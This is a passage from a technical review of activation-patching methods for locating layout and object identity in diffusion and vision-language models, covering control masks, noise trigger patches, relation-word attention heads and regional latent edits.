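Patching these tokens at layer 20 raises the probability to 0.74, so recovery is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80. Outside the mask, the LPIPS distance from the target is 0.03, less than the 0.05 that a small change in guidance causes. The effect is large inside the mask and almost absent outside it, so the cat appears to be localised at the animal's positions.

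The experimenter then moves the patching mask to 192 tokens on the sofa but still scores the animal's region. The table gives the results for layer 20 and an earlier layer.

| Patched positions | "Cat" at layer 20 | Recovery | "Cat" at layer 8 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Sofa, equal area | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

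At layer 20, patching the sofa turns the dog into a cat almost as well as patching the dog. Information about the cat must already be available at the sofa's positions, and later layers can move it back to the animal. The outside score couldn't detect this because the sofa looks the same in both runs. Choosing the layer with the highest recovery would therefore be a mistake. Layer 8 has lower recovery, but the evidence of localisation is much better there because the effect largely disappears when the mask moves.

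The best method is to compute the difference between the object mask and the control mask for each pair, then average the differences. Wu and Summa did this with attention blocking and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the pairs many times. Blocking the most-attended token moved images an LPIPS distance of 0.347, compared with 0.053 for one random token. With five tokens, the distances were 0.436 and 0.104. The distances for the most-attended tokens are higher than the 0.189 above because this experiment blocked the same tokens in all attention heads. The comparison with random tokens shows that the choice of tokens mattered, and a regional patch needs the same comparison.

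### What each control catches

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Patch the target with its own activations | A fault in the code that changes the image by itself |
| Move a mask of equal area elsewhere | An effect that doesn't depend on the chosen region |
| Copy from a source with an unrelated prompt | Damage that passes for a transfer |
| Patch everything except the object | A claim that only the object's positions hold the information |
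| Enlarge and shrink the mask | A result that depends on how someone drew the outline |
| Repeat with several seeds and prompts | A result that holds for only a few pictures |
| Paste the source's final latent into the target's and decode | Outside changes that come from the decoder |

Wu and Summa ran their modified attention code with the intervention switched off and got 100 images identical to the originals, pixel for pixel. Patching a run with its own activations is a stricter test, because the code also has to save the activations and write them to the right positions.

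A control mask should match the object mask in shape as well as area. A set of 192 scattered tokens has a far longer border than a compact block of 192, so it mixes activations from the two runs in more places. It also helps to match the distance to the image edge and the typical size of the activations. Several control masks are better than one, since a single mask could happen to cover an unusual position.

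The experimenter can also copy activations from an unrelated run, such as one that generates a bicycle against a wall. If the dog disappears with this source too, its disappearance in the cat experiment is weak evidence that the patch transferred object identity, because activations from another run can destroy the dog whatever they depict. The appearance of a cat is better evidence because it depends on what the source depicts, so the experimenter should score "cat" and "dog" separately.

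Changing the mask size is especially informative when the object's outline is uncertain. Growing a 12 by 16 token mask by one token on every side increases its area by 31%, and shrinking it by one reduces the area by 27%. If recovery rises sharply after the mask grows, this suggests that the original mask did not cover the whole object, or that the immediate surroundings matter. Enlarging the control mask by the same amount tests whether the extra area alone could produce the rise.

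Repeating the experiment also guards against selecting a layer that scored well by chance. A sweep over hundreds of layers and steps will contain some high scores by chance, so the experimenter should choose the layer on one set of pairs and report its score on another. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from a different intervention, amplifying position signals in Qwen2-VL-2B to correct wrong answers about where objects were. Choosing the best strength for each image corrected 54.5% of the errors, while a single strength chosen on other images corrected 18 of 52, or 35%.

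To make the latent composite, the experimenter completes the source and target runs without patching, replaces the target's final latent with the source's inside the mask, and decodes the result. The denoiser never processes this mixture, so any difference from the target image outside the mask comes from the decoder. If a patched run changes the surrounding pixels no more than the composite does, there is no evidence that the denoiser spread the effect.

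### Seams and copied outlines

The denoiser may turn the mismatch at the boundary between source and target activations into a dark line, a fold in a blanket or an extra ear. A perceptual score includes such an artefact in the patch's measured effect, and a classifier may misidentify it as part of a cat.

The border can make up much of a mask. In a block of 12 by 16 tokens, 52 of the 192 tokens (27%) lie on the edge. Scoring the inner 140 separately shows whether the region as a whole changed. A ring one token wide around the mask contains another 60 tokens. If almost all of the effect outside the mask falls within this ring, a seam is a likely explanation, though a real shadow would also fall there. Patching from the unrelated source helps distinguish the two, because it also creates a seam but should not produce a cat's shadow.

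Some experimenters soften the mask so that its values fall gradually from 1 to 0. This reduces the visible line, but the positions in between hold a weighted average of two activations, which may be unlike any activation the model normally produces. A soft mask also makes it harder to identify exactly which positions were responsible for the effect.

A patch can also copy an object's outline along with its identity. Inside a region that covers both animals, the source activations determine which positions show the cat and which show the sofa. A detector may then report a cat mainly because of the pointed ears and the curve of the back. The copied activations might carry only the outline, while the target prompt supplies ordinary fur.

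Shrinking the mask to the animal's interior leaves the target's outline in place. If the result is a dog's outline filled with a cat's face and coat, the patched activations carried more than the outline. A cleaner test uses two animals in the same pose with nearly the same outline. The mask can also introduce a shape, for instance if the experimenter copies activations from an image of a brick wall through a cat-shaped mask. If the detector then detects a cat, the outline alone is enough to trigger it.

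### When patching the object is not enough

Cui and colleagues found a case where a mask around only the objects would have led to the wrong conclusion. They studied image understanding, not generation. In their experiment, a vision encoder turns a picture into tokens, and a language model uses these tokens to answer a question.

The simplest pictures showed three coloured squares in a row or a column. The question was about the colour of the square on one side of the middle one. Cui and colleagues prepared a second picture and copied its right-hand tokens to the left of the first picture, and its left-hand tokens to the right. They chose the colours so that each copied square matched the colour of the square it replaced. Only the information about left and right changed, so they avoided the problem of copying several properties at once.

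In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Copying the squares together with the strips of background above and below them reliably switched the answer to the colour on the opposite side, whether the patch was applied to the encoder's output or to the language model's layers up to layer 24. Each setting used 100 pairs, and results were similar with shapes, everyday objects and photographs.

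A linear probe suggested why. Cui and colleagues trained this simple classifier to read an object's place in the row from the activations at that object's tokens. When they applied it to the background, it assigned whole strips of empty tokens the same place as the object they lined up with. The patching experiment showed that the model used this information.

The strips are also much larger than the squares. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the grid is 12 by 12 tokens, each square covers 2 by 2 tokens, and each strip is 4 tokens wide. A full-height strip therefore covers 48 tokens, 12 times as many as a square. This comparison alone can't separate the effect of the background from the effect of a larger mask. Patching 48 background tokens that are not in line with the object would help separate the two.

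Song and colleagues compared masks of different sizes in three other vision-language models. Strips again restored the right answer more often than boxes around the objects, but patching all the image tokens restored it much more often than either. They also tested the reverse direction by copying activations from a run with the opposite answer, and averaged the results over all layers. The table gives the share of answers that switched.

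| Model | All image tokens | Objects and strips |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 62.9% | 34.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 69.1% | 11.6% |
| Pixtral | 51.2% | 5.1% |

Even the strips therefore missed much of the information the models used. A mask that follows the visible object can fail because the relevant information lies in the background, and extending the mask to the nearest background may not be enough.

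The result may carry over only partly to image generation. A vision-language model can gather the evidence for its answer from any image token, while each position in a diffusion model also has to produce its own part of the picture. The experiment is still a good reason to try larger masks before concluding that an object's activations, or the image positions in general, lack a piece of information.

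### Redundant information

The same study shows how one source of information can hide another. Cui and colleagues removed the position signal from the encoder's output by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that had appeared alone in the middle of a picture. They took the background tokens from an empty picture. Accuracy on the coloured squares in Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected by chance.

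They then copied only the squares' tokens again, and this time the answer switched when they patched layers 11 to 20. The language model had worked out the order of the squares itself and stored it at their positions. In the intact model, the stronger signal from the encoder had masked this second mechanism, so patching the squares alone seemed to have little effect.

In Pixtral, unlike the other models, copying the strips changed the answers only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers where copying the squares' tokens worked after the removal. Cui and colleagues conclude that Pixtral's language model seems to construct the order with little help from the encoder. Pixtral was also much less accurate, scoring 55% on the coloured squares. The same patch can therefore fail for different reasons in different models.

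In a diffusion model, the prompt is an obvious second source of information about an object's identity. Suppose an experimenter overwrites the activations at a cat's positions with a dog's, and the cat survives. Replacing "cat" with "animal" in the prompt from the patched step onwards would remove this second source. If the same patch then turns the cat into a dog, the cat's positions were necessary once the word was gone.

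Redundancy also limits what Wu and Summa can conclude about Stable Diffusion 3. They blocked the most-attended tokens in up to three layers and found that images still matched their prompts. This shows that the match didn't require attention to those tokens in the tested layers. The information in the tokens may still have been necessary, because other layers could read it.

### Positions that describe the whole picture

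A patch over one object can also transfer information about others. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which doesn't generate images, to count black squares and rectangles. One picture contained two objects, and the other contained only one of them, at the same position. Copying the shared object's activations from the two-object run into the one-object run should change nothing if those activations encode only that object.

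In the middle layers, the predicted count rose from one to two. The reverse patch lowered it from two to one. The activations at the shared object's positions therefore contained some information about the rest of the picture. This information was imprecise. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle from a picture of three objects into a picture of the rectangle alone, the count reached two but never three. They tested 20 pairs and report the same pattern.

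They also trained probes to predict the count from the activations. In the final layers, the probes did this from an object's positions with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those positions no longer changed the answer. The places where a classifier can find information may therefore differ greatly from those where the model still uses it.

Activations at some positions depend on evidence elsewhere in the picture. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), Han, Kim and Kwak describe a feature of the image encoder CLIP they call "Despair". It was strongest at a patch of bare floor, but a pile of spilled pills and a frowning face together produced it. They found this by tracing the activation back through the network to the patches that contributed most. Showing the encoder only those patches on a blank canvas restored features better than showing it the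 patches where the features were strongest.

Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand. At layer 22, about 14% were most active away from what caused them, while such features were rare in early layers. They acknowledge that this judgement was partly subjective. In a patching experiment, copying the floor's activations could transfer "Despair" even though nothing on the floor caused it. Repeating the patch at earlier layers can help reveal the false location, because the effective region should move towards the pills and the face.

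Diffusion transformers may store less of this global information at image positions. Many vision transformers for image recognition store information about the whole image in a few background patches, which have unusually large activations. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, found no comparable patches in most of the diffusion transformers they examined. Large text-to-image models had them only occasionally, and not in the later layers. The researchers suggest that a diffusion model can't set any positions aside for this because its training error depends on every position.

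Starodubcev and colleagues trained models with extra tokens that had no place in the image, and some of these tokens came to hold information about the whole image. A probe could read the image's class from some of them with about 90% accuracy. The absence of unusually large activations at ordinary positions doesn't prove that those positions hold only local content, but it makes it less likely that a few background positions store information about the rest of the image.

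Text tokens can play this role in existing models. Wu and Summa recorded 48,000 most-attended tokens in Stable Diffusion 3, and all but one were text tokens. Their measure favours text because it averages over all attending positions, most of which are image positions. Still, the result suggests that a control mask on the image will rarely cover a most-attended token.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found a clear case in Qwen-Image, which wraps the prompt in a chat template so that five template tokens follow the prompt's own words. At the output of the text encoder, these tokens contain almost no information about the prompt. When Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, the typical image barely changed.

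Inside the transformer, the template tokens pick up the object's identity. Li and colleagues generated an apple in a single denoising step and stopped the template tokens from attending to the image positions. Doing this in the first two blocks was enough to make the apple disappear. Stopping the template tokens from attending to the prompt's words left the apple intact. The information had passed from the words to the image positions, and from there to the template tokens.

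Wu and Summa's finding that Stable Diffusion 3 could do without its most-attended tokens need not contradict this. Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template, and Wu and Summa blocked only a few tokens in layers 6, 12 and 18, whereas Li and colleagues cut off all the template tokens from the start. The measures also differ, and a CLIP score averaged over many prompts might not reflect changes that are obvious in a single picture of an apple.

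A regional patch could fail if it comes after this transfer. If, after the second block, the experimenter overwrites the dog's positions with copied activations that encode a cat, the template tokens may already encode "dog" and pass that information back to the image.

Huang and Chang's shared-object test would also work in a generator. The source prompt could be "a red ball and a cat" and the target prompt "a red ball and a dog", with the ball in the same place in both images. The experimenter copies only the ball's activations from the source to the target. If the dog becomes a cat, the ball's positions carried information about the cat, so a successful patch at the animal's positions would not show that its identity is stored only there.

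## Locating layout: initial noise, early steps and relation words

An image generator starts with only random noise and a prompt. If the sampler adds no further randomness, these two inputs fully determine the image, including where each object appears. If a dog changes sides between two images, the difference must come from the noise when only the seed changed, and from the text when only "left" was changed to "right". It is less obvious whether one patch of noise is enough to place an object, how the model turns a relation word into a location, and at which step the layout becomes hard to change.

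### Trigger patches in the noise

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models* that some regions of the initial noise, which they call trigger patches, attract objects. By their definition, an object consistently appears at a trigger patch's location, and the same patch works for different objects, depending on the prompt.

In their basic demonstration, they generated 25 images from different prompts with the same initial noise, then added up the masks of the objects in them. The resulting heatmap gives the share of images in which an object covered each pixel. The objects clustered on the left with one initial noise but had no clear pattern with another.

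To find trigger patches on a larger scale, they drew 20,000 noises and used 25 prompts, five for each of five objects such as a bear or a handbag. They then measured how far the centres of the detected objects were spread:

trigger entropy = ½ × (variance of horizontal centres + variance of vertical centres)

This measure is an average variance, despite its name. For nearly 10% of the initial noises, it was close to zero across five prompts for a sports ball, so the ball appeared in almost the same place each time.

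In the most direct test, Ban and colleagues cut a trigger patch out of one initial noise, injected it at an arbitrary position in another, and generated an image. This is a displaced patch applied to the latent before the denoiser runs. They counted the injection as successful when the detected object's bounding box covered more than 75% of the patch. They also tried artificial patches.

| Content written into the region | Success rate |
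|---|---|
| Fresh Gaussian noise | 8.5% |
| Strongest natural trigger patches | 44.5% |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.2 | 29.0% |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.5 | 90.0% |

Moving a patch of noise can therefore change where an object appears, though even the strongest natural patches failed more than half the time. The artificial patches, made of noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, contained no plan for a picture, but objects appeared at their locations twice as often as at those of the natural patches. Ban and colleagues conclude that trigger patches are statistical outliers, which the denoiser tends to turn into objects.

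They also trained a detector to predict object boxes from the noise alone. It scored 0.325 on mAP50, which counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one well enough. When they shuffled the boxes between noises before training, the detector still scored 0.201. Shuffling leaves only the diffusion model's general tendencies, such as placing objects near the centre, so these could account for more than half of the original score. A version that also predicted the object's class scored only 0.091. The noise seems to influence an object's position much more than its identity.

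A position specified in the prompt can conflict with the one favored by the initial noise. Ban and colleagues prompted for various objects "on the right side", using one initial noise with a strong trigger patch on the right, one with a strong patch on the left, and one with dispersed patches.

| Where the object appeared | Trigger patch on the right | Trigger patch on the left | Dispersed patches |
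|---|---|---|---|
| On the right | 63.5% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| On the left | 6.3% | 32.5% | 10.0% |
| On both sides | 6.3% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| Unclear | 23.9% | 23.7% | 53.7% |

With the patch on the left, the object's position followed the prompt in about a third of the images and the noise in about another third. Each column uses a single noise sample, so the exact percentages could change with another sample. A larger test, with ten prompts containing "left" or "right" and 500 images per prompt, supports the same conclusion. The object appeared on the correct side in 57.1% of ordinary runs. Redrawing the noise until the detector found a trigger patch on the requested side raised this to 83.6%.

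### Shifting the whole noise

In *Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise*, Khan, Reynaud and Kainz (2024) shifted the entire initial noise sideways in Stable Diffusion v1.5, wrapping the columns that left one edge around to the opposite edge. The picture and the attention maps of the prompt's words moved with the noise. Khan et al. propose that the prompt determines what appears and the noise determines where.

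This result follows partly from the network's design. Suppose that shifting the latent by S shifts the denoiser's prediction D by the same amount:

D(S z) = S D(z)

A deterministic sampler such as DDIM, which Khan and colleagues used, updates every position by the same rule. If the initial latent is shifted, it stays shifted at every step, and so does the finished image. This would happen whether an object's position depended on a single patch of noise or on the arrangement of the whole noise. The experiment therefore shows that placement depends more on the noise than on fixed coordinates, but it doesn't show which part of the noise matters. In practice the shift carries through only approximately, and the outlines of objects changed somewhat between the shifted images.

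Most of Khan and colleagues' further experiments also used ControlNet, an additional network that makes the image follow a supplied map of regions. They moved this map together with the noise, so either could have moved the objects. But in one example, where they made the change halfway through denoising, a remnant of the old rock stayed behind the new one. The partly formed rock in the latent survived even though the map no longer placed a rock there.

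These results from 2024 may not apply equally to newer models. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Layer-wise Instance Binding for Regional and Occlusion Control in Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* that earlier layout methods, including those that place objects by changing the noise, worked well on U-Nets but are difficult to adapt to diffusion transformers. They were reviewing earlier work and did not test trigger patches in a transformer.

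### Outlines and depth in early activations

The denoiser's activations also contain information about layout long before a person can recognise anything in the noisy picture. The main early evidence comes from *Beyond Surface Statistics*, in which Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) generated images with Stable Diffusion v1.4 in 15 steps and trained linear probes on the outputs of its self-attention layers. One probe separated the salient (most prominent) object from the background, and another predicted each pixel's relative depth. They trained the probes on 246 images and tested them on 371, using labels from existing segmentation and depth models.

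They scored the object masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. They scored depth with the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Activations probed | Object mask, Dice | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Untrained denoiser, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Decoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
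| Decoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Both probes had nearly reached their final accuracy after a third of the run. In one example, the object's outline was already visible in the probe's output at the second step. The decoder's low scores at step 5 indicate that the noisy latent did not contain the layout in an equally simple form, so the denoiser had to compute it.

To test whether the model used this information, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg kept the prompt and initial noise fixed and moved the object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations in the self-attention layers of the U-Net's up-blocks by gradient descent until the probe predicted the moved mask. Across 1,855 edits, the median Dice score between the requested mask and the object in the new image was 0.69. The object in the original image already scored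 0.46 against the requested mask, because the shifts were often smaller than the object.

A similar edit of the depth map, applied to all self-attention layers for three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Continuing either edit for more steps added little, and object-mask edits that began late could not move the object effectively.

In a few hand-made examples, copying an object's shape to a second place in the depth map made a second object appear there. The prompt was unchanged and the edit didn't specify what the object was, so the model must have filled the new shape using the prompt and the rest of the scene.

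These experiments show that early activations can override the layout that the same noise would otherwise produce. They are weaker evidence about exact locations, because the gradient could change activations anywhere in the edited layers. A regional patch would limit the change to chosen positions.

### Object features at the first step

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) extended this work from a single salient object to the objects named in a prompt. It also used Stable Diffusion v1.4, but replaced the probes with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Here, each vector had 1,280 numbers and the dictionary had 5,120 features, of which at most 10 or 20 could be active at a position.

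They trained separate autoencoders for the start, middle and end of a 50-step run, using the updates from three attention blocks near the U-Net's bottleneck. To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and outlined the objects in the images with detection and segmentation models. They gave a feature an object's name if the intersection over union between its active region and the object's mask was above 0.5.

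They used the labels to predict the finished layout from a single step. At each position, they turned the labels of the strongest features into a word vector and compared it with the vector of a noun from the prompt. The positions with the closest match formed the predicted mask. For the first step, the bottleneck features gave a mean intersection over union of about 0.26 across 5,000 new prompts. If the predicted and actual regions were the same size, about 41% of each would overlap the other. The prediction improved up to the middle of the run and then changed little. Features from the up-block, which has a finer grid, gave more accurate masks.

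The activations at the first step depend only on the noise, the prompt and what the model learned in training, so the layout information must come from these. The score of 0.26 doesn't separate their contributions. If the model usually puts a person in the centre, a method that ignored the noise would also predict some of the masks. Comparing each predicted mask with an image generated from the same prompt but different noise would measure how much of the score is possible without information from the noise. The shuffled boxes provided a similar baseline for the trigger-patch detector.

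The interventions provide stronger evidence. Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quadrant of the image by editing the update of the bottleneck's attention block. With f as the sum of all feature vectors labelled with the object's name, the edit was:

- inside the quadrant: new update = update + β × f
- outside the quadrant: new update = update − f

They scaled β at each position by the overall strength of the active features there. The bottleneck has 8 by 8 positions, so a quadrant covers 16 of them. The method steers with learned features, since nothing comes from a source run. The subtraction was meant to switch the features off outside the quadrant, but a fixed subtraction removes exactly the right amount only where a feature's strength is 1.

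They tested ten objects in all four quadrants and used a segmentation model to locate each object's centre. Random placement would succeed 25% of the time.

| Stage of the run | Approximate share of the steps | Edit strength β | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | First 40% | 4,000 | 80% |
| Middle | Next 40% | 400 | 35% |
| Late | Last 20% | 1,000 | 23% |

The early edits clearly moved objects, and the late ones did not. But the comparison does not isolate timing, because the early edits were ten times as strong as the middle ones and used a different set of features. Strength alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, since the late edits were stronger than the middle ones yet did not move objects. A cleaner test would try several strengths at every stage and compare the best result from each.

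In one middle-stage example, Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top-left quadrant, which already contained a teacup. The teacup turned into a book, and the large book stayed where it was. This suggests that the edits stopped working because they could no longer rearrange the picture's regions, though they could still change what filled them.

Editing early activations can also change the layout when the edit has nothing to do with placement. When Tinaz and colleagues added features for styles such as "cartoon" at every position, the early edits changed the composition without producing the style. The average LPIPS distance from the original image was 0.653 for early edits, 0.385 for middle ones and 0.114 for late ones. Middle edits changed style best, moving the image closer to the intended concept in 93% of cases, compared with 69% for early edits. A change of layout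 after an early edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited feature represents layout. The quadrant test avoids this problem because a general disturbance would not move objects to the requested quadrant 80% of the time.

### How relation words place objects

To follow a prompt such as "red square above blue circle", transformers that receive the prompt through cross-attention have to turn the word "above" into a difference between image positions. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, studied this in small transformers they trained from scratch. The images showed two coloured shapes on a grey background, and the prompts used eight relations, including "above", "left" and the four diagonals. The largest model had 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

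One version replaced the text encoder with a table that gave each token a fixed random vector, and added a signal for word order. Since no vector contained information about neighbouring tokens, the transformer had to combine the words itself, which it did in two stages.

Head 8 in layer 2 places the first object. Its queries depend on an image token's position and its keys depend on the relation word, so the attention score at position p for word w is approximately

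score(p, w) = (W_q × position code of p)ᵀ (W_k × vector of w)

where W_q and W_k are learned matrices. For "above", the scores form a smooth gradient that is highest at the top of the image. For "below and to the right", the map is the sum of the maps for the two directions. The head then writes a signal into the high-scoring positions that marks them as the place for the first object. It is active from the first denoising step, when the image still contains only noise.

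In head 3 of layer 4, image tokens that carry the mark attend to the word for the corresponding shape, such as "square", and receive information about it. This head is most active between steps 4 and 8 of 14. To test its connection to the relation head, Wang and colleagues gave it only position codes and the relation head's output. The marked locations attended selectively to "square", and this pattern was weak without the mark.

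They then removed one head's attention to the relevant words at a time.

| Head removed | Accuracy measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation head (layer 2, head 8) | Spatial relation | 67% | 33% |
| Object head (layer 4, head 3) | Shape | 90% | 76% |

Removing any other head had little effect on these measures, so the relation head is important for placement. It isn't the only source of placement information, because 33% is still well above the one in eight expected by chance. The smaller drop for shapes suggests that other heads can supply much of the missing information.

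With T5, a pretrained text encoder, the transformer got the relation in a different way. T5 combines information across the words of a prompt before the image model receives them, so the vector for "circle" in "square above circle" can already contain the relation. When Wang and colleagues hid the relation word from the image model, accuracy barely changed. Hiding the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%. Hiding the second lowered it by 50% and also damaged the shapes and their colours.

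They confirmed this by editing the second shape word's vector, subtracting the part for "lower left" and adding three times the part for "lower right". In their examples, the objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. One head in layer 3 translated the relation part of the vector into a gradient over image positions, much as the relation head did in the other model. A version with the CLIP text encoder worked similarly, although removing its two relation heads also affected shapes and colours somewhat.

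The T5 route was easily disrupted. Adding "the" before the second object lowered relation accuracy from 81% to 50%, while the model with random word vectors stayed at about 85%. In images 128 pixels wide, the average offset between the two objects went from less than one pixel to about 34 pixels horizontally and 25 vertically. The extra word had changed the second object's vector, and the image model processed the change as a direction.

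These models are far simpler than commercial generators. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained text-to-image transformer, but it handled spatial relations so poorly that only 8 of 30 object pairs were usable. For the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", the relation words carried most of the spatial information and the nouns carried some. Three heads were candidate relation heads. This fits the idea that a few specialised heads handle spatial relations, but one prompt is not enough to establish that PixArt-Sigma uses the same circuit as the simpler models.

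The finding complicates regional patching. In the T5 model, overwriting the relation word's vector would have little effect, even though the relation stated in the prompt clearly affects the image's layout. A patch confined to image positions could also fail, because the relation head would mark the original location again at the next denoising step.

### Rearranging an early latent

Chen, Bai and colleagues provide the closest evidence on newer models. Their method, LayerBind, controls where objects appear and which one is in front, using FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It relies on the observation that rearranging regions of the latent at an early step rearranges the finished picture. They show this with example images but do not report how often it holds.

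LayerBind's method adds more evidence. It copies the initial noise from the region where each object should go and denoises each copy in a separate branch. Each branch uses a prompt for its object alone but can still attend to the background. In a few layers that respond strongly to text, the branch attends only to itself and its prompt, so that the background cannot suppress a small object. After 20% of the steps in FLUX, or 25% in Stable Diffusion 3.5, LayerBind writes each branch into the main latent, starting with the object furthest back. This is a regional patch of the latent at a single step. Extra attention within each region then reinforces the objects until 70% of the run is complete.

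An ablation separates the early and later parts. The test prompts described three to five overlapping objects in front of or behind one another, and a vision-language model scored how well the images matched these relations. Unmodified FLUX scored 18.86.

| Text-only layers in the early branches | Later reinforcement | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 38.36 |
| No | Yes | 43.65 |
| Yes | No | 50.98 |
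| Yes | Yes | 52.55 |

The early patch raised the score from 18.86 to 50.98 without later reinforcement, so the arrangement persisted through the remaining 80% of the run. The full scene prompt also describes the arrangement and could have helped preserve it, but unmodified FLUX scored far lower.

The branches start from the noise already at the chosen location. The complete method placed objects correctly in about 92% of cases, so if that noise strongly biased the region toward an empty background, the regional prompt could usually override it. This limits how decisive trigger patches can be in FLUX, at least when the model receives a separate prompt for each region. The noise could still strongly influence placement in an ordinary run.

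Chen, Bai and colleagues developed this as a control method, so they did not include the tests that a localisation claim would need. They did not paste the same object into a different place for every pair, remove the position from the later prompt, or compare the result with an unrelated patch. Their results are stronger evidence that an early arrangement persists than that any particular activations created it.

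### Noise, early image or text

The experiments support three explanations of where layout comes from. The initial noise could determine it, the partly formed image could hold it after the first few steps, or the text could keep steering objects into place throughout the run. A displaced patch could help to distinguish them if the prompt also gives a conflicting position. For example, if a dog stands on the left in the source run, the experimenter could move its region to the right in the target run, fill the old location with background, and use the prompt "a dog on the left".

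| Main source of the layout | Noise moved before the first step | Latent moved after a quarter of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Initial noise | Dog appears on the right | Dog stays on the right |
| Partly formed image | Little or no consistent effect | Dog stays on the right |
| Text | Dog appears on the left | Dog on the right fades, or a second dog appears on the left |

Existing results don't fit any single row. Moving a strong trigger patch succeeded 44.5% of the time, so the noise affects layout but doesn't determine it alone. When the noise and the prompt conflicted, the layout followed each about equally often. For the later patch, LayerBind's results favour the partly formed image, but the prompt matched the patch in those tests.

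The most plausible account combines all three. The initial noise makes some positions more likely, relation words influence the arrangement from the first step, and the layout gradually builds up in the latent until it is hard to change. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, editing the depth map for the first 20% of the steps was enough, while editing the salient object took the first 33%. Tinaz and colleagues succeeded with edits during the first 40%, and LayerBind fixes the arrangement after 20% to 25%. In the small transformers, the shapes became visible at their final positions between steps 4 and 6 of 14. These fractions are only roughly comparable because samplers distribute noise levels differently over their steps.

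Moving the latent after a quarter of the run moves both the partly formed image and the noise, so it does not separate their effects. The latent at any step is a weighted sum of the denoiser's estimates of the clean image and the noise, so an experimenter could move each term separately. Moving only the image term would test whether the image formed so far is sufficient, and moving only the noise term would test the same for the noise. The separation is imperfect because an error in one estimate appears in the other with the opposite sign, but the two patches should still give different results if one source dominates.

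Patching hidden states into a different location could test the role of relation words more directly. In the small transformers of Wang and colleagues, the relation head depends on a position code that the model adds to the image tokens at the input. If the experimenter moves a region of the latent, the model adds the code for the new location, and the head still marks the left side as "left". But hidden states moved from left to right can keep their old code, so the head may mark their new location as "left". The dog could then appear on the right even though the text determined its placement. The patch would probably have to continue over several early steps.

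Patches of the initial noise also need a control, since any region with an unusual spread of values can attract an object. Shuffling the positions within a trigger patch keeps the same values but destroys their arrangement. If the shuffled patch attracts objects just as often, the unusual values are responsible, and the patch contains no more specific information about the layout.

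## Locating object identity: object positions, channels and text tokens

The initial noise influences where an object appears much more than which object it is, so the object's identity must come mainly from the prompt. A regional patch can test whether identity information then stays at the object's positions. Identity can mean the kind of object, such as a cat, or a particular individual, such as one person's face. A model may store these two kinds of identity in different places, and most experiments test only one.

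### Copying strong channels inside an object mask

The most direct evidence from recent models comes from Turri and colleagues, who studied massive activations (channels with values far larger than the rest) in five transformers: FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5. For each image and layer, they averaged each channel over the image tokens and ranked the channels by the absolute value of this mean.

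To draw the mask, they clustered the image tokens into two groups by the 12 highest-ranked channels and took the more active group as the subject. On FLUX.2-klein, the mask's mean intersection over union with the subject's outline was about 0.5 across 1,600 prompts, measured at the last denoising step in layer 10, the best layer.

This score averages the subject overlap and the background overlap, so even a useless mask can score fairly well. If the subject fills 30% of the image, a mask that marks everything as background scores (0 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.35. A score of 0.5 therefore means the mask finds the subject only roughly. The best layer was 11 in FLUX.1-dev, 44 in Qwen-Image and 56 in FLUX.1-schnell, although the two FLUX.1 models have the same number of blocks.

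The patch itself copies a larger set of channels. Let P(p) be 1 at the subject's positions and C(c) be 1 for the chosen channels, and 0 otherwise. Then

M(p, c) = P(p) × C(c)

is the mask in the usual patching formula, so the target run keeps its own values in all the other channels at the subject's positions. The mask and the channel ranking both come from the source run, and the patch acts at every denoising step. Since the 3,515 pairs combine unrelated prompts, the source's mask may cover only part of the target's subject.

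To choose the settings, Turri and colleagues divided each network into lower, middle and upper thirds and varied how many image-token and text-token channels they copied. Copying more image-token channels moved the result towards the source. Patches in the middle third preserved the content of both prompts best, and also copying text-token channels added little. They chose to copy 1,024 image-token channels (512 in SANA 1.5) and no text-token channels in the middle third of the network, which is 19 of the 57 blocks in FLUX.1.

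These settings were selected because their results were about equally similar to the source and the target and matched both prompts well. The sweep therefore found the layers where patching best mixes two images. A layer where patching turned the target completely into the source would have ranked lower, even if it held more of the object's identity.

### What the masked patch establishes

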